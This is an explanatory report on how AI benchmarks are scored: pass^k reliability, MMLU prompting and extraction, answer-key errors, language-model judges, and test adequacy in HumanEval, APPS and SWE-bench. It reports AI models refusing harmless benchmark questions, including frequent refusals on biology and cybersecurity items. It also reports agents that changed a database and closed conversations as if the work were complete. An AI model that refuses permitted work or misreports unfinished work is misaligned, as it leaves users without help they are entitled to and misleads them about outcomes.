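The researchers kept an original prompt only if at least one of five models answered it wrong at least once in four attempts. They applied the same rule to variants, using seven models. Reviewers also had to find each original prompt simple, relatable and surprising for a leading model to get wrong.

The scores therefore reflect performance on known weak spots, and a model's error rate on ordinary easy questions is probably much lower. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished collecting prompts, so they did not choose the prompts to make those models fail. But the seven models used to select prompts included three from Google, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. If newer models share the weaknesses of earlier models from the same company, the benchmark could be somewhat harder for Google's and Anthropic's models.

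"Easy" also needs qualification. Four people tried each original prompt once, without tools, and the researchers kept a family only if at least three of them solved its original prompt. On the remaining prompts, people were right 90.8% of the time, below GPT-6.2 Astra's 97.8% on the whole benchmark. Nobody measured how often one person would get all 16 attempts right. If someone had a 90.8% chance of being right on each attempt and their errors were independent, they would get all 16 right 21% of the time, so 92.4% is not obviously worse than human reliability.

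Small grading errors also compound, because one wrongly rejected answer makes the whole run count as a failure. An audit of the benchmark's grader, itself a language model, flagged about 0.3% of all attempts as possibly correct answers marked wrong. If such errors were random, they would lower a perfect model's score by nearly five points when all 16 attempts must succeed.

### Reliability beyond repetition

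Repeated runs measure only part of what people mean by a reliable agent. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) points out that τ-bench measures consistency but doesn't test what happens when someone rewords a request or a tool breaks. Rabanser and colleagues propose 12 metrics for consistency, robustness to such changes, predictability (whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results) and safety (how often it breaks rules and how much harm follows).

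The study tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks that have no known errors. Each agent attempted each task five times under identical conditions. It then faced paraphrased instructions, changed data formats, and tools that had a 20% chance of failing.

They measure consistency of outcomes by averaging (2p − 1)<sup>2</sup> over the tasks, where p is the observed success rate on each task. The value is 1 for a task that an agent always solves or always fails, and 0 for one it solves half the time. This measure separates consistency from ability more completely than pass^k does, since an agent that never succeeds scores 1.

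The main finding is that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months in which accuracy rose substantially. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely detectable on GAIA. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from one run to the next but in a different order. Most still performed well when tools broke or formats changed, but rewording an instruction could hurt their performance. Newer models broke fewer rules and stated their confidence more accurately on average, but on GAIA they were no better at predicting which tasks they would fail.

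Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they can do a task in more ways. Another possible explanation, at least for outcomes, is that weaker models fail more tasks on every attempt, and the paper's formula counts repeated failure as consistency.

The study used one scaffold per benchmark, and its newest models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are older than most of those in *Humanity's First Exam*. The study is good evidence that accuracy and reliability can improve at different rates, but weaker evidence about the best agents at the end of 2026.

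### Harmless variation, refusals and retries

Critics can object that pass^k is too harsh because it may count reasonable variation as failure, treats a refusal like a wrong answer, and does not reflect that people can often try again.

Variation in wording or method does not lower pass^k if the grader accepts any correct outcome, as τ-bench's database check largely does. The objection is stronger where an instruction has several sensible readings and the grader accepts only one. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) examined this in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, using OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a desktop computer. One agent built on GPT-5 had a pass@10 of about 78% and a pass^10 of about 36%. The researchers then rewrote the instructions to state what the grader would check. In separate tests, they allowed up to five retries after a failure, with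 or without an explanation of what had gone wrong.

| pass^3 on OSWorld | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Clarified instructions | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Retries after notice of failure | 55.7% | 66.8% | 49.6% |
| Retries with an explanation | 63.2% | 70.6% | 63.4% |

Vague instructions caused part of the apparent unreliability, and retries helped every model. But pass^3 stayed well below 100% even with clear instructions. The retries also relied on the benchmark's own grader to report each failure, much as oracle selection does.

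Retrying works when someone can detect the failure and undo it, but in practice failures are often hard to see. Li and colleagues examined almost 80,000 failed attempts at their business tasks. In 81% of them, the agent had changed something in the database and ended the conversation as if the work were complete. In 67%, the last tool it used also returned no error message. A customer would have had little reason to ask again, and a second attempt would have started from a database the first had already altered.

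Removing the randomness doesn't solve the problem either. A model that always gave the same output would have a pass^k equal to its pass@1, which only helps if that output is right. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues made the outputs of three smaller models as repeatable as they could. Pass^3 rose for two of them (from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA, for example) but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for the third, a Qwen model.

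The complaint about refusals is partly fair, because pass^k gives zero both to an agent that declines to act and leaves the customer's booking as it was, and to an agent that causes harm by changing the wrong booking. *Humanity's First Exam* counts refusals as failures because its questions are harmless, but it also reports their effect. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on 1.6% of attempts, and without those refusals its family score would have been 67.4% instead of 63.0%. With both scores, readers can decide how much weight to give refusals.

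### Choosing a rule for a use

| Use | Suitable score |
|---|---|
| Searching for a proof or program that an automatic check can confirm | pass@k, with k set by the budget |
| Drafting work that a person reviews before it takes effect | pass@1, averaged over several runs |
| Handling the same kind of request repeatedly without review | pass^k, with a separate measure of how harmful the failures are |
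| Completing a chain of different steps | Success rate on the whole chain |

How much consistency matters depends mainly on whether someone checks the output. Rabanser and colleagues point out that coding assistants became popular despite their inconsistency because programmers catch the mistakes. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant, but it could be unacceptable if its actions take effect without review. Even in supervised work, retries take time. Sun and Hansen (2026) leave pass@k out of *BC-Bench*, a benchmark of 101 tasks in the programming language of Microsoft's Business Central, because engineers care more about whether an agent works when asked than whether one of many retries succeeds.

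The order of two scaffolds on pass^k can depend on a single task. In their results with Claude Opus 4.6 as the model, the Claude Code scaffold fixed 68.5% of bugs on average and GitHub Copilot fixed 65.1%. On pass^5, Copilot led by one task, with 50.5% to Claude Code's 49.5%.

Even a perfect record over 20 attempts is weak evidence that an agent is reliable enough for unattended work. An agent with a 90% success rate on a task has a 12% chance of succeeding 20 times in a row. An evaluator needs about 3,000 consecutive successes to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. Aviation regulators, by comparison, aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. The pass^k benchmarks described here can expose an unreliable agent, but their three to 20 attempts per problem are far too few to certify that an agent is reliable.

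## How multi-domain question-answering benchmarks are scored

General-knowledge benchmarks usually grade one answer per question, without retries or voting among attempts, so their headline score is top-1 accuracy. That score still depends on how the evaluator words the prompt, extracts the model's answer, compares it with the answer key and averages over subjects.

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, the best-known of these benchmarks. It has 14,079 test questions, each with four options, in 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to professional medicine. Students collected the questions by hand from free online sources such as practice exams. The largest version of GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model, scored 43.9%, and online workers without special training scored 34.5%. The estimate for experts, 89.8%, combines top candidates'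 real exam results with educated guesses for subjects without such results.

### From the prompt to an answer

An MMLU prompt opens with a line that names the subject. Up to five solved examples from that subject follow, then the new question with its options, and finally the word "Answer:". The evaluator compares the probabilities the model assigns to "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next token and takes the most probable letter as the model's answer, so the model doesn't have to generate any text.

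This method ranks a short list of options, much as an image classifier does, and temperature cannot change the result. But it ignores all tokens except the answer letters. Suppose a model gives "B" a probability of 30%, the other three letters 10% between them, and "The" 60%. The evaluator records B, although the model would most likely have started a sentence with "The", which might have ended in a different answer. *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of small language models, describes a variant that takes the most probable token overall and compares the four letters only if that token isn't one of them.

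In the other method, the model writes a response and a program extracts the chosen letter. Models that reason before answering need this method because their answer comes at the end. *Chain of Thought Still Thinks Fast* (2024) points out that MMLU places few restrictions on prompting, which makes it hard to compare scores from different evaluators.

### How much the scoring method matters

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, scored one model, Qwen3-14B, on the same 1,000 MMLU questions in four ways:

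| Scoring method | MMLU score |
|---|---|
| Written answer, no solved examples | 77.2% |
| Written answer, five solved examples | 75.2% |
| Letter probabilities, plain prompt, five solved examples | 75.8% |
| Letter probabilities, chat-style prompt | 21.1% |

The last score is below the 25% expected from blind guessing. In that run, the scorer read the letter probabilities at the start of the reply, but with a chat-style prompt the model did not reliably begin with a letter. The other three methods give scores within two points of each other, which is still enough to change the order of closely matched models.

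In a similar comparison, the gap between scores from written answers and scores from letter probabilities was 12.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 for Mistral-7B, so no fixed correction can make the two methods comparable. Scores can also depend on the order of the solved examples. When Verma tried five orderings of the same five examples with Qwen3-8B, its MMLU score ranged from 35.8%, with the original order, to 69.8%. Five orderings with one model are too few to show how large this effect usually is, but the range is a good reason to keep the order fixed when comparing models.

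When a model writes out its answer, the rule used to extract the final answer can change the score. Verma applied three extraction rules to the same set of Qwen3-8B responses to the 1,319 GSM8K math word problems. Taking the last number in each response gave a score of 90.4%, and taking the number after a special answer marker gave 87.9%. A looser rule, which looked for phrases such as "answer is", gave 54.6% because it often picked up a number from the middle of the calculation. Length limits can also cause false rejects. When Verma cut responses off at 256 tokens, 59% of them hit the limit and the score was 51.6%, compared with 93.2% at 1,024 tokens.

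Extraction can also favor some models over others. *The Metanym Game* (2026) includes an audit of twelve models' responses to GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions. Counting only answers with an explicit final statement lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 80.8% to 77.3%, or by seven questions. Two other models lost three and six questions, and the other nine lost none.

### Averaging over questions or subjects

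An evaluator can average over all the questions or average the 57 subject scores. If subject s has n<sub>s</sub> questions and the model's accuracy on it is a<sub>s</sub>, the two averages are

$$\text{question average}=\frac{\sum_s n_s a_s}{\sum_s n_s}\qquad\text{subject average}=\frac{1}{57}\sum_s a_s$$

MMLU's smallest subjects have 100 test questions each. The largest has 1,534, according to *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026), so it accounts for 10.9% of the average over all questions but 1.8% of the average of subject scores. A ten-point gain on that subject raises the average over all questions by 1.1 points and the average of subject scores by 0.2.

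Hendrycks and colleagues weight their averages by the number of questions. This has little effect on GPT-3's average, which is 43.9% with weighting and would be 44.2% as a plain average of its scores in four broad areas (humanities, social science, STEM and other).

Either average can conceal a weak subject. GPT-3 scored 69% on US foreign policy and 26% on college chemistry. A forecast or a safety rule may therefore require a minimum score on every subject, which makes the lowest subject score decisive. That score is much noisier than an average. For a subject with 100 questions and a true accuracy of 75%, the standard error is

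$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75\times0.25}{100}}\approx 4.3\text{ percentage points}$$

For the average over all 14,079 questions, the same calculation gives about 0.4 points.

The lowest score is also biased downward, because it tends to come from a subject where the model was unlucky. If a model had a true accuracy of 75% on all 57 subjects, with 100 questions in each, its lowest score would average about 65%. A model with a true accuracy of 80% on every subject would have a 0.5% chance of scoring at least 75% on all of them. With a true accuracy of 85%, the chance would be 84%. The bias is smaller on MMLU itself, where most subjects have more than 100 questions and a few are clearly harder than the rest.

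### The guessing floor

The guessing floor is the score a model would get by guessing at random, which is 25% when each question has four options. If GPT-3 knew some answers and guessed at random on the rest, its score of 43.9% would mean it knew only about 25% of the answers.

Guessing also reduces how much each question reveals about a model. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, work out the loss with a standard model from educational testing. Their subject is exams in which people may use AI, but the same formula applies to multiple-choice questions. A test-taker knows the answer with probability F, and otherwise guesses and succeeds with probability c. The probability of a right answer is then

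$$P=F+(1-F)\,c$$

The information in a question measures how precisely the result locates the test-taker's ability. Guessing reduces this information, multiplying it by 1 − c/P, where c is the probability of guessing correctly and P is the overall probability of a correct answer. A question's difficulty is the level of ability at which F, the probability of a correct answer without guessing, is one half. At that level, the factor equals (1 − c)/(1 + c).

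| Chance of knowing the answer | Information kept with four options | Information kept with ten options |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23% | 47% |
| 50% | 60% | 82% |
| 90% | 73% | 89% |

The loss is greatest on questions that are too hard for the model, where most of its right answers are lucky guesses. In the middle row, a four-option test needs about 36% more questions than a ten-option test to measure ability equally well.

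According to a summary of *MMLU-Pro*, this harder successor to MMLU has ten options per question instead of four, more questions that require reasoning, and 14 broad subjects instead of 57. The extra options lower the expected accuracy from guessing to 10% only if they are plausible. A model that can easily rule out six of the ten would still average 25% by guessing among the other four.

An uneven answer key can also raise the score a model could get without knowing any answers. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) lists how often each letter is correct in MMLU's subjects. In college chemistry, D is the right answer to 41 of the 100 questions, so answering D every time would have scored 41%, well above GPT-3's 26%.

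MMLU-Pro scores are now far above chance. Vals AI's *MMLU Pro* (2026), an independent evaluator's leaderboard page, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 92.38%, Claude Opus 5 at 91.59% and Claude Fable 5 at 91.50%. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports a margin of ±0.27 points for the top score.

### Errors in the answer key

A model can lose points because the answer key is wrong. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 100 randomly chosen questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. The resulting dataset, MMLU-Redux, labels each question as sound or as having one of five faults: an unclear question, unclear options, no correct option, several correct options, or a wrong key. The experts found faults in more than 9% of the sample, and Gema and colleagues estimate that 6.49% of all MMLU questions are faulty.

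The faults are concentrated in a few subjects. In virology, 57% of the sampled questions were faulty, and about a third had the wrong answer marked as correct. Some college chemistry questions had lost option D because a program had split the question text and turned part of it into option A. In one formal logic question, (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C is marked correct and F ∧ L ∧ ¬C is marked incorrect, although the two are equivalent.

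Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 60% on the original virology questions and 91% on only those without errors. A model's lowest subject score may therefore reflect errors in the answer key more than the model's ability.

Gema and colleagues also report large changes in ranking, but some of these are weak evidence. Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th to a tie for first on virology when they counted only the sound questions. The sample had only 43 sound virology questions, and one question separated the four models tied for first from those tied for fifth. In human sexuality, GPT-4's score fell from 91% to 43%. Removing faulty questions could cause such a drop only if at least 84% of the questions were faulty, far more than in virology, the worst subject, so something else must have differed between the two evaluations.

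The estimated error rate sets an approximate upper limit on meaningful MMLU scores. A model that answered every sound question correctly and never matched the answer key on a faulty one would score 93.5%. If it matched the key on a quarter of the faulty questions, it would score 95.1%. The limit is only approximate because some faults are mild enough that a good model would still choose the expected option. But a score in the high 90s would suggest that the model had learned some of the key's mistakes. Leading models already score above 90%, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), so the remaining differences between them may depend heavily on faulty questions.

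Expert review is expensive, so researchers have tried to find errors automatically. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses the answers of 114 models to seven benchmarks to flag suspicious labels. Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95% had real problems, many of them copied unchanged from older datasets. But a method with high precision can still miss most errors. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) tested a different set of warning signals on 373 questions that the MMLU-Redux experts had already checked. The best combination flagged 11 questions, including four of the nine faulty ones. Automatic audits can help reviewers decide where to look first, but a question that passes one may still have a wrong key.

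### GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam

As MMLU became easier for models, evaluators turned to harder questions. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes GPQA Diamond as a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, which experts wrote and checked so that non-experts could not easily guess the answers. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions across dozens of subjects, some multiple-choice and some with short written answers, according to Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam*. Its organizers accepted a question only if leading models had failed it, so early scores were low partly because of this selection. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) records a later gain of 30 percentage points in a single year.

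The scores below come from two developers' announcements, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*:

| Model | GPQA Diamond | Humanity's Last Exam, with tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.0% | 57.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.3% | Not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.6% | Not given |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 93.7% | 65.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 93.7% | 63.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.6% | 63.8% |
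| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not given | 67.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Not given | 74.2% |

The GPQA scores span 3.4 points, or about seven questions, which is as many as Gemini 3.1 Pro lost through stricter answer extraction. With only 198 questions, a score of 96% has a standard error of 1.4 points, so the ranking is not very informative. OpenAI also reports each model's highest score at any level of reasoning effort. Taking the highest of several noisy scores biases the result upward, just as taking the lowest subject score biases it downward.

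Scores differ much more on Humanity's Last Exam, where GPT-6 Astra, which ranks first on GPQA Diamond, has the lowest score listed. These scores also depend on the setup. OpenAI reports 65.0% for Claude Fable 5.1, while Anthropic reports 65.6%. For Claude Fable 5, OpenAI lists 63.8% with tools, while Artificial Analysis measured 53% in a run where the model refused 9% of the questions.

Refusals can affect scores far more than extraction or rounding. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* reports that the model often refused questions related to biology or cybersecurity, so the evaluators passed those questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The GPQA Diamond score with this fallback was 93.18%. Counting refusals as failures reduced it to 55.56%, a difference of about 74 of the 198 questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from DeepLearning.AI's newsletter. The higher score measures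 the two models together and is relevant to users who have the fallback switched on. The lower score measures Claude Fable 5's performance alone, but understates its knowledge. Vals AI also used fallback models for Claude Fable 5.1, so that model's leading MMLU-Pro score may include answers from older models.

### Grading by language model

A multiple-choice answer either matches the key or doesn't, but a written answer can be right in many forms. For the short answers in Humanity's Last Exam, evaluators generally have a language model compare each response with the reference answer, so that "0.5" and "1/2" can both count. This avoids many of the false rejects that simple text matching would cause, but the judge can make mistakes of its own. If a model's true accuracy is a, and the judge rejects a share r of right answers and accepts a share f of wrong ones, the expected score is

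$$a(1-r)+(1-a)f$$

If a judge accepts 2% of wrong answers and rejects 2% of correct ones, a true accuracy of 5% becomes a score of 6.8%, because nearly all the answers are wrong and some of them pass. A true accuracy of 60% becomes 59.6%, because the errors nearly cancel. At 96%, false rejects far outnumber false accepts, and the score is 94.2%. Judge errors therefore distort scores most on benchmarks that are very hard or nearly solved.

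The audit of *Humanity's First Exam* flagged judge errors in 0.3% of attempts, but that benchmark has easy questions. A judge probably makes more mistakes on expert questions, where it must decide whether two technical expressions mean the same thing. The reference answers can also be wrong. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) systematically checked and revised Humanity's Last Exam.

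For longer answers, evaluators often give the judge a rubric, which is a list of separate criteria. They can award partial credit or require an answer to meet every criterion. Requiring every criterion compounds failures, as requiring success on every attempt does, and it also compounds the judge's errors. A judge that wrongly rejects 2% of satisfied criteria would fail almost 10% of perfect answers graded on five criteria.

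*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) applies the strict rule to a benchmark of 522 questions about pictures and videos, such as whether a car would fit between two others. Claude Opus 5 judges each criterion using the reference answer, and a model passes a question only if its answer meets every criterion. The best of the 25 models, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6%, while people scored 93.1%. The strict rule explains little of that gap, because people had to meet the same standard and the questions average only 1.4 criteria each. Claude Opus 5 was also tested and scored 30.5%, so any bias toward its own answers did not put it near the top.

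Open-ended questions also have a guessing floor, but evaluators have to measure it. When Guo and colleagues removed the pictures and videos, GPT-6 Astra still scored 6.6%, mostly on questions with only two plausible answers. It passed just four of the 522 questions on all three blind attempts.

Peh and colleagues propose a scoring method between partial credit and a single pass mark. They sort the criteria into ordered bands, from the minimum the task requires to harder extras. A band counts only if the answer meets every criterion in it and in all the bands below. A serious error also caps the score. This method distinguishes an answer that lacks a refinement from one that fails at the basic task, whereas a strict pass mark would fail both and partial credit could give them similar scores.

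## How code-generation benchmarks are scored

Most programming problems have many correct solutions, so an evaluator grades a program by running it on test cases rather than by comparing its text with a reference answer. Each test case pairs an input with the output a correct program should produce. The score depends on how the evaluator combines the test results, and on whether the tests accept every correct program and reject every incorrect one.

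### Two scores for the same programs

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues collected the 10,000 problems in APPS from websites where programmers practice and compete. They set aside half of them for testing, at three levels of difficulty:

| Level | Test problems | Typical problem |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 1,000 | Count the vowels in a string |
| Interview | 3,000 | Work with trees or graphs, as in a technical job interview |
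| Competition | 1,000 | Solve a task from an advanced high-school or college contest |

The model reads a description in ordinary English and writes a Python program, which the evaluator runs on an average of 21 test cases. Suppose there are N problems, and the program for problem i passes a<sub>i</sub> of its m<sub>i</sub> test cases. The benchmark has two scores:

$$\text{test case average}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{a_i}{m_i}\qquad\text{strict accuracy}=\frac{\text{number of problems with }a_i=m_i}{N}$$

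Strict accuracy counts a problem as solved only if the program passes every test. If a model's program for each problem passed 19 of 20 tests, perhaps because it mishandled an empty list, the model would score 95% on the test case average and zero on strict accuracy. A model that passed every test on half the problems and failed every test on the rest would score 50% on both measures.

The two scores also conflicted in the original results. On interview problems, the open model GPT-Neo had a higher test case average than the largest GPT-2 model (9.85% against 9.11%) but a lower strict accuracy (0.57% against 0.70%, or 17 problems against 21). On competition problems, GPT-Neo passed 6.5% of the tests on average but solved no problems. Passing some tests doesn't necessarily show partial understanding, because a program that always prints "NO" passes half the tests for a yes-or-no problem if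 half the answers are "NO".

Hendrycks and colleagues reported the test case average because strict accuracy was so close to zero that it could hide improvements. They expected later researchers to drop the average, and Chen and colleagues did so the same year when they tested Codex on APPS. Chen and colleagues also set a three-second time limit, which made a large difference on harder problems. If programs that timed out on some tests but gave no wrong output had counted as correct, Codex's pass@1,000 on interview problems would have risen from 3.70% to 7.94%.

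### Five attempts from beam search

The APPS paper also reports what happens when a model may submit five programs per problem and the hidden tests pick the best one. These are GPT-Neo's results on introductory problems from 2021:

| | Top-1 | Top-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Test case average | 14.7% | 19.9% |
| Strict accuracy | 3.9% | 5.5% |

The paper's abstract reports that GPT-Neo passes about 20% of the test cases on introductory problems, but doesn't mention that this takes five attempts. Extra attempts can also make a small model look better than a large one. Over the whole test set, the smallest GPT-2 model passed an average of 10.75% of the test cases with five attempts, while a GPT-2 model 15 times its size passed 7.96% with one.

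GPT-Neo's five programs came from beam search, a decoding method that develops several texts in parallel, rather than from independent sampling. At each step, the decoder considers possible next tokens for each unfinished program and keeps only the five most probable results. The finished programs are all highly probable under the model and often share most of their text, so they may well share a mistake too. They form a ranked list, so this top-5 score is closer to ImageNet's than to pass@5.

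Chen and colleagues nevertheless list GPT-Neo's 5.5% as "raw pass@5", next to a Codex figure that, unlike GPT-Neo's, comes from random sampling. With one attempt, the two models scored almost the same on introductory problems (3.90% for GPT-Neo and 4.14% for Codex). With five, Codex rose to 9.65%, a gain of 5.5 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for GPT-Neo. Some of that difference may come from the more varied attempts that sampling produces, and some may come from the models themselves, but these figures don't separate the two.

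### Counting tests as attempts

In *Beyond Pass@k: Measuring Reliability and Security of Agentic Code Generation* (August 2026), Jiang, Zheng and colleagues criticized software that applies the pass@k formula to the tests of a single program instead of to separate attempts. Such software sets n to the number of test cases and c to the number that the program passed. A different paper, also called *Beyond Pass@k*, introduced Cover@τ.

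Their example has two programs, each of which passes 40% of its tests. One passes four of ten, and the other passes two of five. Putting these numbers into the pass@5 formula gives

$$1-\frac{C(6,5)}{C(10,5)}=0.976\qquad\text{and}\qquad 1-\frac{C(3,5)}{C(5,5)}=1$$

Neither program is correct, yet both get nearly perfect scores, and the one with fewer tests scores higher. The formula has calculated the chance that the program passes at least one of five tests drawn at random, which doesn't indicate whether another attempt would succeed. Test results from one program are also far from independent, since a single bug can make many tests fail.

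To show how large the error can be, Jiang and colleagues simulated three coding agents making eight attempts at each of ten tasks. The faulty calculation gave an average pass@5 of 0.966, while the correct one gave 0.042. Because the data were simulated and the only faulty software the paper identifies is the researchers' own benchmark, CodeBench, the paper provides little evidence of how common the mistake is elsewhere. The corrected measure, which they call "reliability@k", is ordinary pass@k.

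Readers can often detect this error from the number of attempts per problem. If the model attempted each problem only once, the results can't support a pass@5 score, however many tests there were.

### When wrong programs pass

Even when attempts are counted correctly, the score is misleading if the tests accept wrong programs. Brown and colleagues point out that unit tests check only a program's external behavior and are less comprehensive than a proof checker. A program can give the right output for every tested input and still fail on others.

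Some APPS problems have only two or three test cases. Hendrycks and colleagues manually checked every GPT-Neo program that passed one of these problems. Eight of the 12 programs that passed problems with two test cases were wrong, as was one of the six that passed problems with three.

The paper describes the first result as a false-accept rate below 1%, because only eight of the 886 wrong programs passed on the 890 problems with two tests. That rate is accurate, but GPT-Neo wrote only four correct programs for these problems, so two-thirds of the programs that passed were wrong. Its apparent strict accuracy on these problems was 1.3%, three times its real accuracy of 0.4%.

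In symbols, suppose each attempt has a probability p of being correct and a probability f of being wrong but passing anyway. Then the share of accepted programs that are wrong is

$$\frac{f}{p+f}$$

When f is 0.9%, this share is 67% for a model that is right 0.45% of the time, as GPT-Neo was here, and under 2% for a model that is right half the time. Tests that are adequate for a strong model can therefore be nearly useless for a weak one.

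Li, Choi and colleagues made a broader estimate when they built AlphaCode. For each benchmark, they took 50 problems that their one-billion-parameter model had apparently solved and read one passing program per problem.

| Benchmark | Attempts per problem | Tests per problem | Passing programs that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 10,000 | 21 | 60% |
| HumanEval | 200 | 8 | 30% |
| CodeContests, original tests | 1,000,000 | 12 | 62% |
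| CodeContests, with added tests | 1,000,000 | 204 | 4% |

To get the result in the last row, the team altered existing test inputs, for instance by changing numbers or swapping letters. They kept a new input only if 30 correct solutions all gave the same output for it, and they dropped problems that still had too few tests. Even with the improved tests, another 42% of the passing programs were correct but too slow for the original contest.

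These percentages are rough because they come from samples of 50. The 60% for APPS has a 95% interval from about 46% to 72%. It doesn't mean the model failed to solve 60% of the problems, since another of its passing programs for the same problem could have been correct. The estimates are also for a small model after a great many attempts, the conditions in which false accepts do the most harm.

### How false accepts grow with k

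Pass@k needs only one program to pass the tests, so each further attempt gives a wrong program another chance to be accepted. Suppose a model can't solve a problem, but each attempt has a 1% chance of producing a wrong program that passes. With one attempt, the chance of false credit is 1%. With 100 independent attempts, it is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%.

The effect is different if the model can also solve the problem properly. False accepts then raise pass@k by

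$$(1-p)^k-(1-p-f)^k$$

This is the chance that none of the k attempts is correct but at least one passes. The table shows it for f = 1%.

| Chance that an attempt is correct | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 points | 9.6 points | 63.4 points |
| 5% | 1.0 points | 6.0 points | 0.4 points |

In the lower row, 100 attempts almost always include a correct program, so the false accepts no longer change the result. The error they cause keeps growing with k only on problems the model cannot solve. These problems matter most when researchers use pass@k at large k to find the limits of a model's ability.

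If a user keeps trying until a program passes the tests, that program is correct with probability p/(p + f), regardless of how many attempts it took. If p is 0.5% and f is 1%, the probability is one in three. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) conclude that when the tests are imperfect, no number of retries can bring a weak model up to the single-attempt accuracy of a sufficiently strong one. On HumanEval and a similar benchmark, they found that less accurate models also produced more wrong programs that passed the tests. When they penalized accepting wrong programs, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

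### HumanEval and its stronger tests

Each of HumanEval's 164 problems gives the model the first line of a Python function and a short description of what it should do. Chen and colleagues wrote the problems by hand because Codex had trained on much of GitHub, which already contained solutions to many published exercises. They wrote an average of 7.7 tests per problem.

*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) showed how much those tests missed. One problem asks for the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT's program sorted them but then converted the result to a set, a data type that doesn't preserve order. The program passed all the original tests but failed when both lists were 6, 8, 1.

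To build HumanEval+, Liu and colleagues had ChatGPT read each reference solution and propose about 30 difficult inputs. A program then repeatedly altered these inputs, for example by adding 1 to a number or duplicating an item in a list, until each problem had hundreds of tests. For each input, the grader compares the model program's output with the reference solution's. This works only if the reference solution is right, and 18 of the 164 were defective. One that checks whether a date is valid rejected December 31, 1999, because it was missing a pair of brackets. The researchers rewrote and tested all the reference solutions. For 83 problems, they also added rules that exclude invalid inputs, so that a program can't fail on an input it would never receive.

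The new tests lowered nearly every score, by up to 19.3% of its original value at k = 1, 24.9% at k = 10 and 28.9% at k = 100. Those are the largest reductions for any model, however, and the pattern differs between weak and strong models:

| Model | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-2B | 18.4% → 15.1% | 39.8% → 34.8% | 66.8% → 55.8% |
| StarCoder | 32.2% → 27.8% | 56.7% → 50.3% | 84.2% → 75.4% |
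| CodeLlama-34B | 52.0% → 43.1% | 82.4% → 73.7% | 95.0% → 89.4% |
| ChatGPT | 69.4% → 62.5% | 88.6% → 82.1% | 94.0% → 91.1% |

CodeGen-2B lost 3.3 points at k = 1 and 11 points at k = 100. ChatGPT lost 6.9 points at k = 1 but 2.9 at k = 100, presumably because 100 attempts usually included a program that was really correct. The formula above predicts this pattern for models with low and high success rates.

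Rankings changed too. With greedy decoding, ChatGPT scored 73.2% on the original tests, level with one fine-tuned version of CodeLlama and ahead of another. On HumanEval+, both CodeLlama versions beat ChatGPT, by two and six problems. Gaps this small are weak evidence that one model is better than another, but the original ranking was no more reliable.

### SWE-bench's two kinds of tests

HumanEval and APPS ask for new, self-contained programs, whereas most programmers spend much of their time changing existing software. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built SWE-bench from such changes. They started with about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular Python projects and kept the accepted ones that resolved a reported issue and changed the project's tests. After they removed those whose tests did not run properly, 2,294 tasks remained. SWE-bench Verified is a subset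 of 500 tasks that human reviewers screened for fairness.

The model receives the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and must produce a patch, a file that specifies which lines to change. The grader applies the patch and runs two groups of tests, described in OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass after the original human fix, so they check whether the patch resolves the issue. Pass-to-pass tests, which programmers call regression tests, pass both before and after the human fix, so they check whether the patch has broken anything else. The model is not shown either group, and a task counts as resolved only if the patch passes every test in both.

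The rule is strict accuracy applied to whole software projects. Partial credit would be even less informative here than on APPS, because an agent that changes nothing would earn some. Every task in the original benchmark has at least one fail-to-pass test, but the median task also has 51 regression tests, which by definition pass when the code is unchanged.

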